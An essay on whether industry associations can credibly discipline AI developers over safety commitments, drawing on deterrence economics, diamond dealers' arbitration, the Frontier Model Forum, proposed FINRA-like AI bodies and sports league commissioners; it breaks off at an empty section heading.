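# Can industry associations credibly discipline their own members on AI safety?

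## What an association needs before it can discipline a member

An industry association is a private body that acts on behalf of its members, which are competing firms in the same industry. Many associations only lobby or share information. Some also write rules for their industry and punish members that break them. Lawyers and economists call these self-regulatory organizations, or SROs. US stockbrokers answer to one, FINRA, which works under a government agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the new body on FINRA.

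Suppose four companies competing to build the most capable AI models agree not to release a new model until an outside team has tested it for dangerous abilities. One company, a few weeks behind a competitor, releases its model with the tests half done, and the other three find out. They can let it pass, complain in private, fine the company or expel it. Whatever they choose, the company can leave. The agreement is only worth something if discipline is credible, meaning that a company expects, before it breaks the rule, that the others will act and that it will lose more from their response than it gains from the violation.

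### The work of discipline

To discipline a member, an association has to write a rule precise enough for somebody to break, detect the breach, judge it, impose a sanction, and then survive the member's reaction. It can fail at any of these five steps.

An association needs a specific rule before it can discipline a member, because a company accused of breaking a promise to test "appropriately" can always argue that it kept it. AI developers have so far mostly written their own safety frameworks, each with its own thresholds. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta's framework calls for mitigations only when a model has every "enabling capability" that a threat scenario requires, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may apply them on partial signs of danger. The same test results could therefore put one company in breach and leave another in compliance. An association that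 held each member only to its own promises would punish the companies that had promised most, so it needs to set a common threshold before it sets up a tribunal.

An association can detect a violation more easily when the victim notices it and complains. A merchant whose customer doesn't pay knows it on the due date and complains. A skipped safety test has no such victim, and most of the people who know about it work for the company that skipped it, so detecting it takes an inspection or a report from an insider. Judging a case is also hard in a small industry, because nearly everyone with the expertise to weigh the evidence works for the accused or one of its competitors.

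The sanctions range from a private warning to expulsion. Between them, in order, are an order to fix the problem, a notice to the other members, a public censure, a fine, and suspension from some or all membership benefits. The harm to the member does not rise steadily from one sanction to the next. A public censure in the week of a large government contract could hurt a company more than any fine its competitors would be willing to vote for. Expulsion, which sounds the most severe, also ends the association's power over the company, which has no membership benefits left to lose and no longer has to follow the rules.

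The member may then pay any fine, sue, or resign. It may also threaten to resign, and if the other members need it badly enough, they will soften the sanction before announcing it.

### When the threat is large enough

The economics of deterrence starts from a simple assumption, which Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company thinking of breaking a safety norm, let g be the gain from the breach, p the probability that the association detects and punishes it, and S the cost of the sanction. The company holds back only if

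p × S > g.

A state can make S very large, because it can seize property and imprison people. A voluntary association can't. Let V be the membership value, meaning everything the firm would lose by leaving or by being expelled. A member that faces a sanction costing more than V will leave and lose only V. So S cannot exceed V, and the best that a voluntary body can do is

p × V > g.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose membership is worth $200 million to a company, an early release would bring it $150 million, and it expects a 50% chance of punishment. The expected loss is 0.5 × $200 million, or $100 million, which is less than the $150 million gain, so the company breaks the rule. A bigger fine would not help, because a company facing a $400 million fine would resign and lose only the $200 million that membership is worth. To deter this breach, the association must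 raise p, the probability of punishment, above 0.75 or make membership worth more than $300 million.

A p of 0.75 is high because p is the product of the rates at which an association detects breaches, finds against the member in the cases it detects, and carries out the sanction in the cases it decides. Even a respectable rate of 80 percent at each stage gives a p of about 0.51, and reaching 0.75 would take roughly 91 percent at all three. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, though he adds that no prominent theory explains why. If they are right, a voluntary body should put effort into inspectors before heavier penalties, which are limited anyway.

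The ceiling can move a little. A member might deposit money that it forfeits on a breach, or sign a contract that a court will enforce even after it has left. Either device raises the cost of walking away, and a company that means to keep the rule should not much mind agreeing to it. (A company that is unsure may mind a good deal, which is informative in itself.)

*Non-Spontaneous Evolution of Private Legal Systems* argues that a newly formed private body cannot enforce cooperation, because the threat of exclusion depends on benefits that the body does not yet provide. V is therefore close to zero at first. The paper argues that the bodies that overcome this obstacle build on institutions that are already useful to their members.

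### Whether rivals will want to punish

The threat of losing a membership, even one worth a billion dollars, deters nobody if the other members would rather not act. For them, the benefits of punishing a breach must outweigh the legal fees, lost dues, bad press and grudges. A company considering a breach can weigh these too, so if it knows its rivals are reluctant to punish, it will think punishment less likely.

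Fear of embarrassment is one reason associations are reluctant to discipline members. When an association exposes a member, outsiders may conclude that the association is watchful or that the industry is rotten. *Does self-regulation work?* (Lima and Núñez, 2015) models this ambiguity as a game between the public and a self-regulatory organization that may be vigilant or lax. A vigilant organization looks harder for fraud, but its vigilance also leaves less fraud to find, so it may expose either more or fewer cases than a lax one.

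Suppose the public initially thinks an association is equally likely to be vigilant or lax. If a vigilant body would find fraud with probability 0.6 and a lax one with probability 0.3, then by Bayes' rule, news of an exposed fraud raises the public's belief that the body is vigilant to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 for a vigilant body and 0.4 for a lax one, the same news lowers that belief to one third, so a body that cares about its reputation keeps quiet.

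Lima and Núñez then had people play the game in a laboratory. The results supported disclosure when the players knew that the vigilant type was more likely to detect fraud, and a cover-up when they knew the opposite. When the players weren't told which was true, as any real association and its public aren't, no pattern had strong support. The two economists conclude that the reputational incentives may be "inherently ambiguous and weak". Laboratory payoffs are very different from a technology company's share price, so the experiment is better evidence that the ambiguity exists than of how much it matters.

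Reciprocity has the same effect. A company that votes for a heavy fine this year can expect a similar one if it commits a breach next year, and in a body with four members, no company can assume it will never be accused. Dues are another problem. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?*, a critique of research on private rule-making, criticizes this research for treating groups as uniform and disregarding how incentives differ among members. If one company pays 40 percent of an association's budget, its threat to leave carries far more weight than a small member's, and the staff who would investigate it know that their salaries depend heavily on its dues.

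The threat of government investigation can offset some of this. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that acts in its members' interests and chooses how often to investigate them for cheating customers. The SRO investigates less often than customers would choose. When the government also threatens to investigate, the SRO investigates more often, but only just enough to keep the government out.

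Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, objects that this favorable result requires a government that can see how strict the SRO is before it decides how to act. Often the government sees only an announcement. In van Koten's model, the SRO then has reason to announce a stricter regime than it applies, and in equilibrium it leaves all the investigating to the government. Experiments with human players supported that prediction. Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy, which is for an outsider to check that the SRO carries out its announced policy. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three AI companies intend to launch their body without government oversight, so someone other than the government would have to do that check.

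Rivals can also punish too much. Expelling a competitor may win its customers for the remaining members whether or not it broke a rule, which is one reason antitrust law limits what they may do together. Excessive punishment is unfair to the member, and it weakens deterrence too. If a company that keeps the rules still faces a probability q of punishment, breaking them only adds p − q to its risk, and the condition becomes

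(p − q) × S > g.

In the earlier example, a q of 0.2 would cut the deterrent from $100 million to $60 million. Members who expect to be punished whether or not they comply have less reason to comply or to remain in the association.

### The diamond dealers

Private discipline has worked in some industries without much help from the state. Scholars use the term "private ordering" for cases where private parties make and enforce rules. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992), a classic study of private ordering in the diamond trade, mainly studies the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. Dealers sold each other stones on credit, often on a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*. Every member signed an agreement to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went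 to court instead.

About 150 disputes a year reached this system, and the arbitrators decided thirty to forty of them. A floor committee handled simpler matters and could fine a member up to $1,000 or bar him from the trading hall for up to twenty days. The arbitrators had more freedom in setting penalties. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to make a full public apology and donate $50,000 to charity.

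The club enforced its judgments mainly through the threat of publicity. It kept a dispute secret as long as the loser paid promptly. If he had not complied within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his picture in its rooms and notified the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. This could put a dealer who relied on credit and contacts out of business almost at once.

Bernstein's explanation of why this works is close to the condition p × V > g. Each dealer in effect posts a "reputation bond", equal to the present value of the future profits he would lose by breaking his word, minus whatever he could recoup elsewhere. This bond corresponds to V for a company in an association. Bernstein also recognized that the bond does not deter cheating on a single deal so large that the gain exceeds the loss of reputation. The trade partly addresses this by usually selling the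 largest stones at public auction, where there is less opportunity for that kind of breach. It is hard to see an equivalent for an AI company whose most tempting breach is releasing its best model.

The trade also made cheating visible. A buyer who makes an offer on a stone has it sealed in an envelope and signs across the seal, so the seller can't show the stone to somebody else in the meantime without breaking the signed seal. The club usually preferred suspension to expulsion, because an expelled dealer has nothing to lose by suing, while a suspended dealer still wants to come back.

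When the club used expulsion for another purpose, it failed. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for disparaging the trade's ethics to the press. Bernstein writes that the real reason was members' opposition to his published price list. The club also sued him for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing. Rapaport went to court, the publicity drew a federal antitrust investigation of the club (which the government later dropped), and the two sides settled. The club took him back, and by the time of Bernstein's article he sat on its board of arbitrators. The club could not get the market to treat him as a cheat because he had not cheated anyone. The case offers some reassurance that excessive punishment can fail, although a target with less support among customers might not have lasted long enough to be reinstated.

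Some of what held the diamond trade together does not travel. Orthodox Jews had long dominated it, and for Orthodox members a rabbinical court's power to exclude a person from the community was a serious threat. Bernstein argues that such closeness may be necessary for a system of this kind to start, but not for it to continue. Three other conditions can be looked for in any industry:

- Repeated dealing. Borrowing a model from the economist Robert Sugden, Bernstein supposes that keeping one's word costs c and that the other side's keeping theirs is worth b. Cheating saves c today and forfeits b if the two meet again, so honesty pays when the chance of another meeting exceeds c/b. (The article prints the fraction upside down, which would call for a probability above one.)
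- A valuable membership. About 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through the hands of a club member, and a dealer without access to the clubs worked at a disadvantage.
- A reputation that travels fast, to people who act on it. Banks and trading partners cared whether a dealer paid his debts. Nobody yet knows whether an AI company's customers would leave over a skipped test.

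An association can also lose these conditions. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) reports that trust among diamond merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. According to the jewellery trade magazine JCK, Israeli diamond disputes of $400,000 or more went to a retired judge, in the hope that a neutral jurist would restore confidence. JCK also reports that a lawyer with long experience of diamond arbitration credited the New York club with restoring its tribunal's credibility.

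Sports leagues, stock exchanges, medical boards, chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators differ from diamond dealers in almost every other respect, but the same five questions can be put to each:

- Who must belong? A firm that can do business just as well outside has an easy exit.
- Who detects breaches, and do they depend on the accused for information or money?
- Who judges, and what do the judges stand to gain or lose from the verdict?
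- What is the worst sanction the body can impose, and has it ever imposed it on a member that mattered?
- What does leaving cost?

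## The bodies AI developers have formed or planned

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The Forum is a non-profit that holds workshops for its members and publishes technical reports, including some on how a company can put a safety framework into practice.

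### Getting into the Forum, and staying in

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three criteria for an applicant:

- Capability. The firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- A safety record. The firm must acknowledge the risks publicly, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It must also have a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
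- Participation. The firm must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

These are all conditions for joining. The page has no rule for suspending or removing a member, and it names nobody who would check whether a member still qualifies. The Forum's bylaws may provide for removal, as non-profit bylaws often do, but a firm reading the membership terms would not learn that it could be removed for a breach.

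The safety criterion would also be hard to fail, because a firm can meet it without ever having delayed a model. The company in the earlier example released a model with the outside tests half done, but it still qualifies because it has a review process that could, in principle, delay a model.

A company would also lose little by leaving. It would give up one channel for hearing about risks from its peers, but it could keep selling the same models to the same customers. In the terms of the previous section, V is small, so even if the Forum wanted to punish a member, it would have little to threaten it with.

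### Sixteen companies and their promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in the month the Forum began. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, report on what models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

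The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

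The companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six Forum members had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other ten companies.

Forum membership may not be the reason for that gap. The Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and such companies would score well anyway. One of the 30 indicators also gives credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and companies earned it largely through Forum membership. That accounts for about 3 of the 34 points in the gap. Early signatories also did better than late ones, averaging 69 percent against 45 percent for the September group. Inflection, the one early signatory outside the Forum, scored only 37 percent, which suggests that membership may help, but one company is too little evidence to be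 sure.

The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A company that secures its model weights well but doesn't disclose how, possibly for good security reasons, gets a zero. On the commitment to secure model weights, eleven of the sixteen companies got zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports work out to about 17.) Only Anthropic documented a program for detecting insider threats. An association could not find the other fifteen in breach on this evidence, but it could reasonably demand more.

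In two other places the shortfall is harder to explain away:

- Apple makes models that generate audio or images, and it scored zero on marking their output. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may excuse some of this.
- All sixteen companies had promised to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they did so beyond what was already public, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

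By contrast, all sixteen companies kept their promise to publish reports on their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since the reports also advertise the models.

Vague wording made some commitments almost impossible to break. For example, the companies had promised to protect children, and Meta earned that point by partnering with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also undermined them. A disciplinary panel would face the same choice in every such case, while a lawyer represented the accused company.

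Companies with low scores faced no penalty, because the commitments included none. Outsiders did the scrutiny. Before Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry, and include a way for the public to verify them, such as a report six months after signing.

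Companies have since written longer promises of their own, called safety frameworks, which have a similar weakness. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found that Elon Musk's company xAI had set numerical danger thresholds without specifying what it would do when a model crossed one. By the time of the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading developers had published fuller frameworks. The institute still judged that these had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who decides. It also urged Anthropic to reverse a change made in version 3.0 of its framework. Whatever the merits of that change, a company that writes its own rules can change one instead of breaking it, which leaves no breach to punish.

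### From a federal regulator to a private one

The heaviest penalties AI developers have faced in this area came from the government. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI changed its next release at the government's request. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes two and a half weeks in which Anthropic negotiated its models' release with no established rules or protocol.

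The punishment was severe, but without published rules a company can't know how to avoid it. In the notation of the previous section, S was very high, and so was q, the risk of punishment for a company that has done nothing wrong. That gave developers a reason to want a regulator, at least a predictable one.

On 25 June, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Walker (2026) announced the proposal as a "middle way" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The industry would pay for the FARO, and a board of independent directors and industry representatives would run it. A federal agency would supervise it and hold an ultimate veto.

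Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggests defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, until somebody devises a better test based on what a model can do. Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a substantially new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed that framework. An outside auditor would check compliance once a year.

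Google adds three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (the summaries developers publish about their models). A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Each protection has a reason, since a detailed audit could help a hacker or a competitor. But together they would leave the FARO with little to act on. An auditor who reads model cards learns what the company chose to write down and could easily miss a test the company never ran. A company that promises to fix a problem before the report is final may leave no breach on the record. Confidentiality also rules out public censure. The New York diamond dealers' club found a better compromise by keeping a dispute secret only as long as the loser paid promptly.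 Google writes about enforcing standards but proposes no penalty for breaking them.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body that would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The body would at first develop the tests with the companies, and later build secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. All frontier models would face the same tests, whatever their country of origin, and other models would be exempt.

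Under the plan, companies would first share models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger is serious enough, but such coordination among competitors would raise antitrust questions.

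The body's power to discipline companies would come almost entirely from the second, mandatory stage. A company that defied it then would lose the American market, which is worth far more than a few weeks' head start on a competitor. In the voluntary stage, the body would have little to take away. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset", but a company would earn the label by building a powerful model, which it would still have after breaking a rule. Prestige could work as a sanction only if companies earned it through good conduct.

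Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk publicly praised the essay. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted independent testing before release but disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the start, like the one that regulates aviation. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States, which would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Of the three, only Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews.

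For a few weeks the government seemed likely to create a body of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that oversees FINRA, and by 20 July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan's funding and the kinds of tests it would require were unclear, according to Claims Journal. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) called enforcement the least developed part of all the proposals then circulating.

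The plan then stalled. According to Stan, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that summarizes reporting by The Information, says the order stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it publicly. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

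Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to discuss a joint standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. By 24 September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

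The idea remained at the end of the summer, but without the government backing that would have strengthened its sanctions. Google's version had a federal agency behind it, and Hassabis's was meant to lead to a legal requirement. Without that backing, a private body can tell a member not to release a model, but if the member releases it anyway, customers can still buy it.

The threat of government action could make up for some of this, as in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, but only if the government is more likely to step in when the self-regulator is lax. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The events of June show that his administration can still act suddenly and forcefully. A company may well fear such a government, but it has little reason to think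 a stricter industry body would prevent it from intervening.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The three companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned tasks: supporting outside testing of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, defining how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying independent auditors. The body's enforcement powers were still unknown when Stan described the plan at the end of September.

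Even without penalties, these tasks would cover a good part of what discipline requires. Defining the old promises would reduce the vagueness that Wang and colleagues found. A reporting rule would help with detection, because hiding an incident would itself be a violation, in addition to whatever caused the incident. Working through the old promises would also help a new body in practice, because companies would find it awkward to object to rules they had already accepted in public.

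Certification might give the authority its strongest leverage, though over auditors more than members. An auditing firm that specialized in frontier AI would have only a handful of possible clients, and losing its certificate could put it out of business, so its V would be large. If the authority withdrew certificates from auditors who approved bad work, members would find it harder to buy lenient reports. This would work only if the authority could act against an auditor whose client was one of its own founders, which would be hard for a body that those founders set up.

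The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. Without its own tests, the authority would rely on reports from the companies it is supposed to check, and could miss a dangerous ability that a developer overlooked or left out.

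Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, and the planners did not expect Meta or most developers of open-source models to be in the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how a private body could make an unwilling company submit.

Companies outside the authority also make it harder to discipline members. If a member is about to delay a model to finish testing and an outside company releases a comparable one, the member would now lose customers by delaying. In the notation of the previous section, g has gone up while the sanction has stayed the same, so members may break a rule they used to follow without having become less honest.

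The choice of leaders will matter too, because they would have to confront the companies that created their jobs. People under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House; Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached some of these people. A well-known chief executive could embarrass the founders by resigning in protest, but would still need a secure term of office and a budget that the founders can't cut.

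Hassabis had wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board of his federally overseen version. If the private body keeps that feature, the founders alone could not vote down a finding against one of their own, though they could still leave or refuse to pay.

By mid-October 2026, the White House had also released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some of the leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path toward self-regulation. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The document could help the planned authority by giving it rules that several companies have jointly accepted. On its own, though, it has much the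 same weakness as the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, which nobody was responsible for checking.

### Who should write the rules

The developers' main argument for industry-funded regulation is that government is too slow and lacks the necessary people. Google argues that a private organization could attract specialists by paying market salaries, and that these specialists could hold security clearances and work with classified information about threats. The organization could also revise its standards as the technology changed. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months to start with, which few government agencies could do.

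This argument is strong for writing rules and detecting breaches, but weaker for judging and punishing them. An expert is better than a generalist at spotting a badly designed safety test, but punishing a large member is usually difficult because somebody stands to lose by it, and expertise doesn't change that. The two kinds of work can also go to different bodies. Thomas's design, for instance, leaves examinations and lighter sanctions to the industry body and major violations to a government supervisor.

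Google's plan also drew criticism for its scope. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, observes that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with threats to national security and public safety. Google would leave matters such as privacy and children's safety mostly to existing laws, with some changes. An association that perfectly enforced rules on national security and public safety would still have no grounds to discipline a member for other kinds of harm.

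Smaller competitors worry instead that the body will be too powerful. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. His complaint, quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

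The membership plans partly answer Cohere. A cartel normally tries to burden its competitors, but the first assessments would apply to the founders' own models, while most of their challengers would be exempt. However, a challenger that caught up would lose its exemption and have to pass tests written by its three largest rivals, just as it was becoming a threat to them. Axios adds that those rivals already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for startups and open-source developers. Board seats for smaller companies and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry would help. Hassabis's plan includes open-source representatives on the board.

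Meta and Nvidia objected for different reasons. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and without scientific basis. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a coordinated slowdown could reduce its sales, but that does not make Huang wrong about the predictions.

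Meta's opposition matters more for the question of discipline, because Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Three other members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want an authority with a broader role, but Meta reportedly advised the president against it. That may be one reason the three companies, all founders of the Forum, plan to create a new body instead of giving the Forum new powers. A new body lets them choose partners who agree with them, but it leaves out Meta, whose restraint they would particularly need.

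Other critics think that no private body would be enough. Stan reports that Bill Gates said this of AI self-regulation in September and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized it. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem. The Standards Authority could answer that complaint if, before it opens, it publishes a list of penalties and names someone outside the three companies who can impose them.

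## Sports leagues

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said what penalties their Standards Authority could impose, or who would impose them. Sports leagues settled both questions long ago. A league is an association of rival firms. Its clubs have separate owners and compete for players, fans and money, but each has signed a contract that allows somebody to punish it. Leagues discipline athletes far more often than they discipline clubs, but athletes are employees, so a club or its owner is a better comparison for an AI developer.

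### The contract that every club signs

In September 1920, prosecutors charged several Chicago White Sox players with fixing the previous year's World Series. Two months later, the club owners chose a federal judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, as American baseball's first commissioner. Some owners tried to limit his authority in the draft of his charter, and Landis refused the job until they gave in. The agreement they signed in January 1921 let the commissioner investigate anything "not in the best interests" of baseball and decide what to do about it. The clubs also gave up their right to challenge him in court.

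The owners took back some of the commissioner's powers when Landis died in 1944. For the next twenty years, clubs could challenge the commissioner's decisions in court, and he could not condemn conduct that the rules allowed. In 1964 the owners restored the old powers. An AI association founded after a public scare might go through a similar cycle, with members giving up the most power while they are frightened.

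Charles Finley, who owned the Oakland Athletics, tested the commissioner's restored powers in June 1976. He agreed to sell the contracts of three star players to Boston and New York for a total of $3.5 million. No rule forbade the sales, but the commissioner, Bowie Kuhn, held a hearing within days and blocked them because he thought they would weaken Oakland and let rich clubs buy success. Finley sued and lost. In *Charles O. Finley & Co., Inc. v. Kuhn* (1978), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that the commissioner could act against conduct that broke no rule. Twenty-one of the 25 parties to the baseball agreement had testified that they understood it that way.

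Baseball's governing agreement capped a club's fine at $5,000, but Commissioner Bowie Kuhn had blocked player sales worth $3.5 million. The judges saw no conflict, because they read the cap as a limit on punishment and Kuhn had acted to prevent harm. An AI association could use the same distinction. If its members gave it the power to delay a release, it would have far more leverage over them than it would from any fine they were likely to approve.

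The judges also enforced the clubs' promise not to sue, but held that a court may still step in when a league breaks the law or its own charter, or when it denies a member the basics of a fair hearing. One of the three judges, Thomas Fairchild, agreed with the result but doubted that such a promise was enforceable in Illinois. He would also have intervened if the commissioner had acted out of malice.

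A year earlier, Kuhn had lost part of a case because of the charter. He had suspended Ted Turner, the head of the Atlanta Braves, for a year and taken away the club's first pick in the next amateur draft, after Turner told a rival owner that he would bid as high as he had to for one of the rival's players. In *Atlanta Nat. League Baseball Club, Inc. v. Kuhn* (1977), the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia called itself "hesitant, but not powerless" to overrule him. It upheld the suspension but struck down the loss of the draft pick, because the charter did not list that punishment. An association that wants an unusual sanction should therefore write it into its charter in advance.

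Athletes have fared little better in court than owners. The NBA suspended the basketball player Jack Molinas indefinitely for betting on his own team to win, and he sued the league for $3 million under antitrust law. In *Molinas v. NBA* (1961), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found the ban on gambling "not only reasonable, but necessary for the survival of the league". Basketball lacked baseball's exemption from antitrust law, so the league's win depended on its rule being reasonable.

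In 2015 the NFL's commissioner, Roger Goodell, suspended the quarterback Tom Brady for four games over a suspected scheme to deflate footballs, and then heard the appeal himself despite Brady's objection. A trial judge threw out the suspension, but in April 2016 a federal appeals court restored it by two votes to one, mainly because the players' union had agreed in its contract with the league that the commissioner could hear such appeals. A company joining an AI association should carefully read the clause on who decides appeals, because a court may well hold the company to it.

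### Removing an owner

The NBA's constitution goes beyond suspension and lets three quarters of the other owners remove an owner who breaks certain rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Donald Sterling and the NBA* (2014). Most of those rules concern debts, gambling and fixed games, but one covers any willful violation of the league's constitution or agreements. The law firm Constantine Cannon pointed to another clause that purports to stop an owner from challenging the league's decision in court.

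Donald Sterling had owned the Los Angeles Clippers since 1981. In late April 2014, a recording of him making racist remarks became public. Within days, NBA Commissioner Adam Silver banned him for life, fined him $2.5 million, the most the NBA constitution then allowed, and asked the other owners to force a sale. Bleacher Report noted at the time that all 29 publicly supported Silver.

The other owners never had to vote, because in May Sterling's wife Shelly agreed to sell the club to Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, for $2 billion. Sterling fought the sale in court and lost, and Ballmer took over in August, less than four months after the recording came out.

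The other owners had good reasons to remove Sterling. Sponsors were leaving the Clippers and players were discussing a boycott of playoff games, so his conduct threatened everyone's income. Removing him also caused the league little disruption, because the club kept its players and its place in the schedule. Even Sterling's family did well financially, since the fine was about an eighth of one percent of the sale price, but he lost the club against his will.

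The NBA was milder in 2022 with Robert Sarver, the owner of the Phoenix Suns, after an investigation into his treatment of employees. Silver suspended him for one year and fined him $10 million, by then the maximum. Villanova University's *The NBA's Constitution ties Adam Silver's Hands* describes critics who wanted a lifetime ban and a forced sale. Sarver announced eight days after the suspension that he would sell anyway. By then a sponsor had threatened to leave and prominent players had criticized the penalty. In both cases, much of the pressure came from sponsors and players. An AI association might get similar help from a member's employees and large customers if it publishes its findings.

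A league can replace an owner and keep the club, but an AI association has no say over who owns or runs its members, so it could not force a similar sale. At most, its members could agree in advance to suspend the executive responsible for a breach.

### A fine the club could afford

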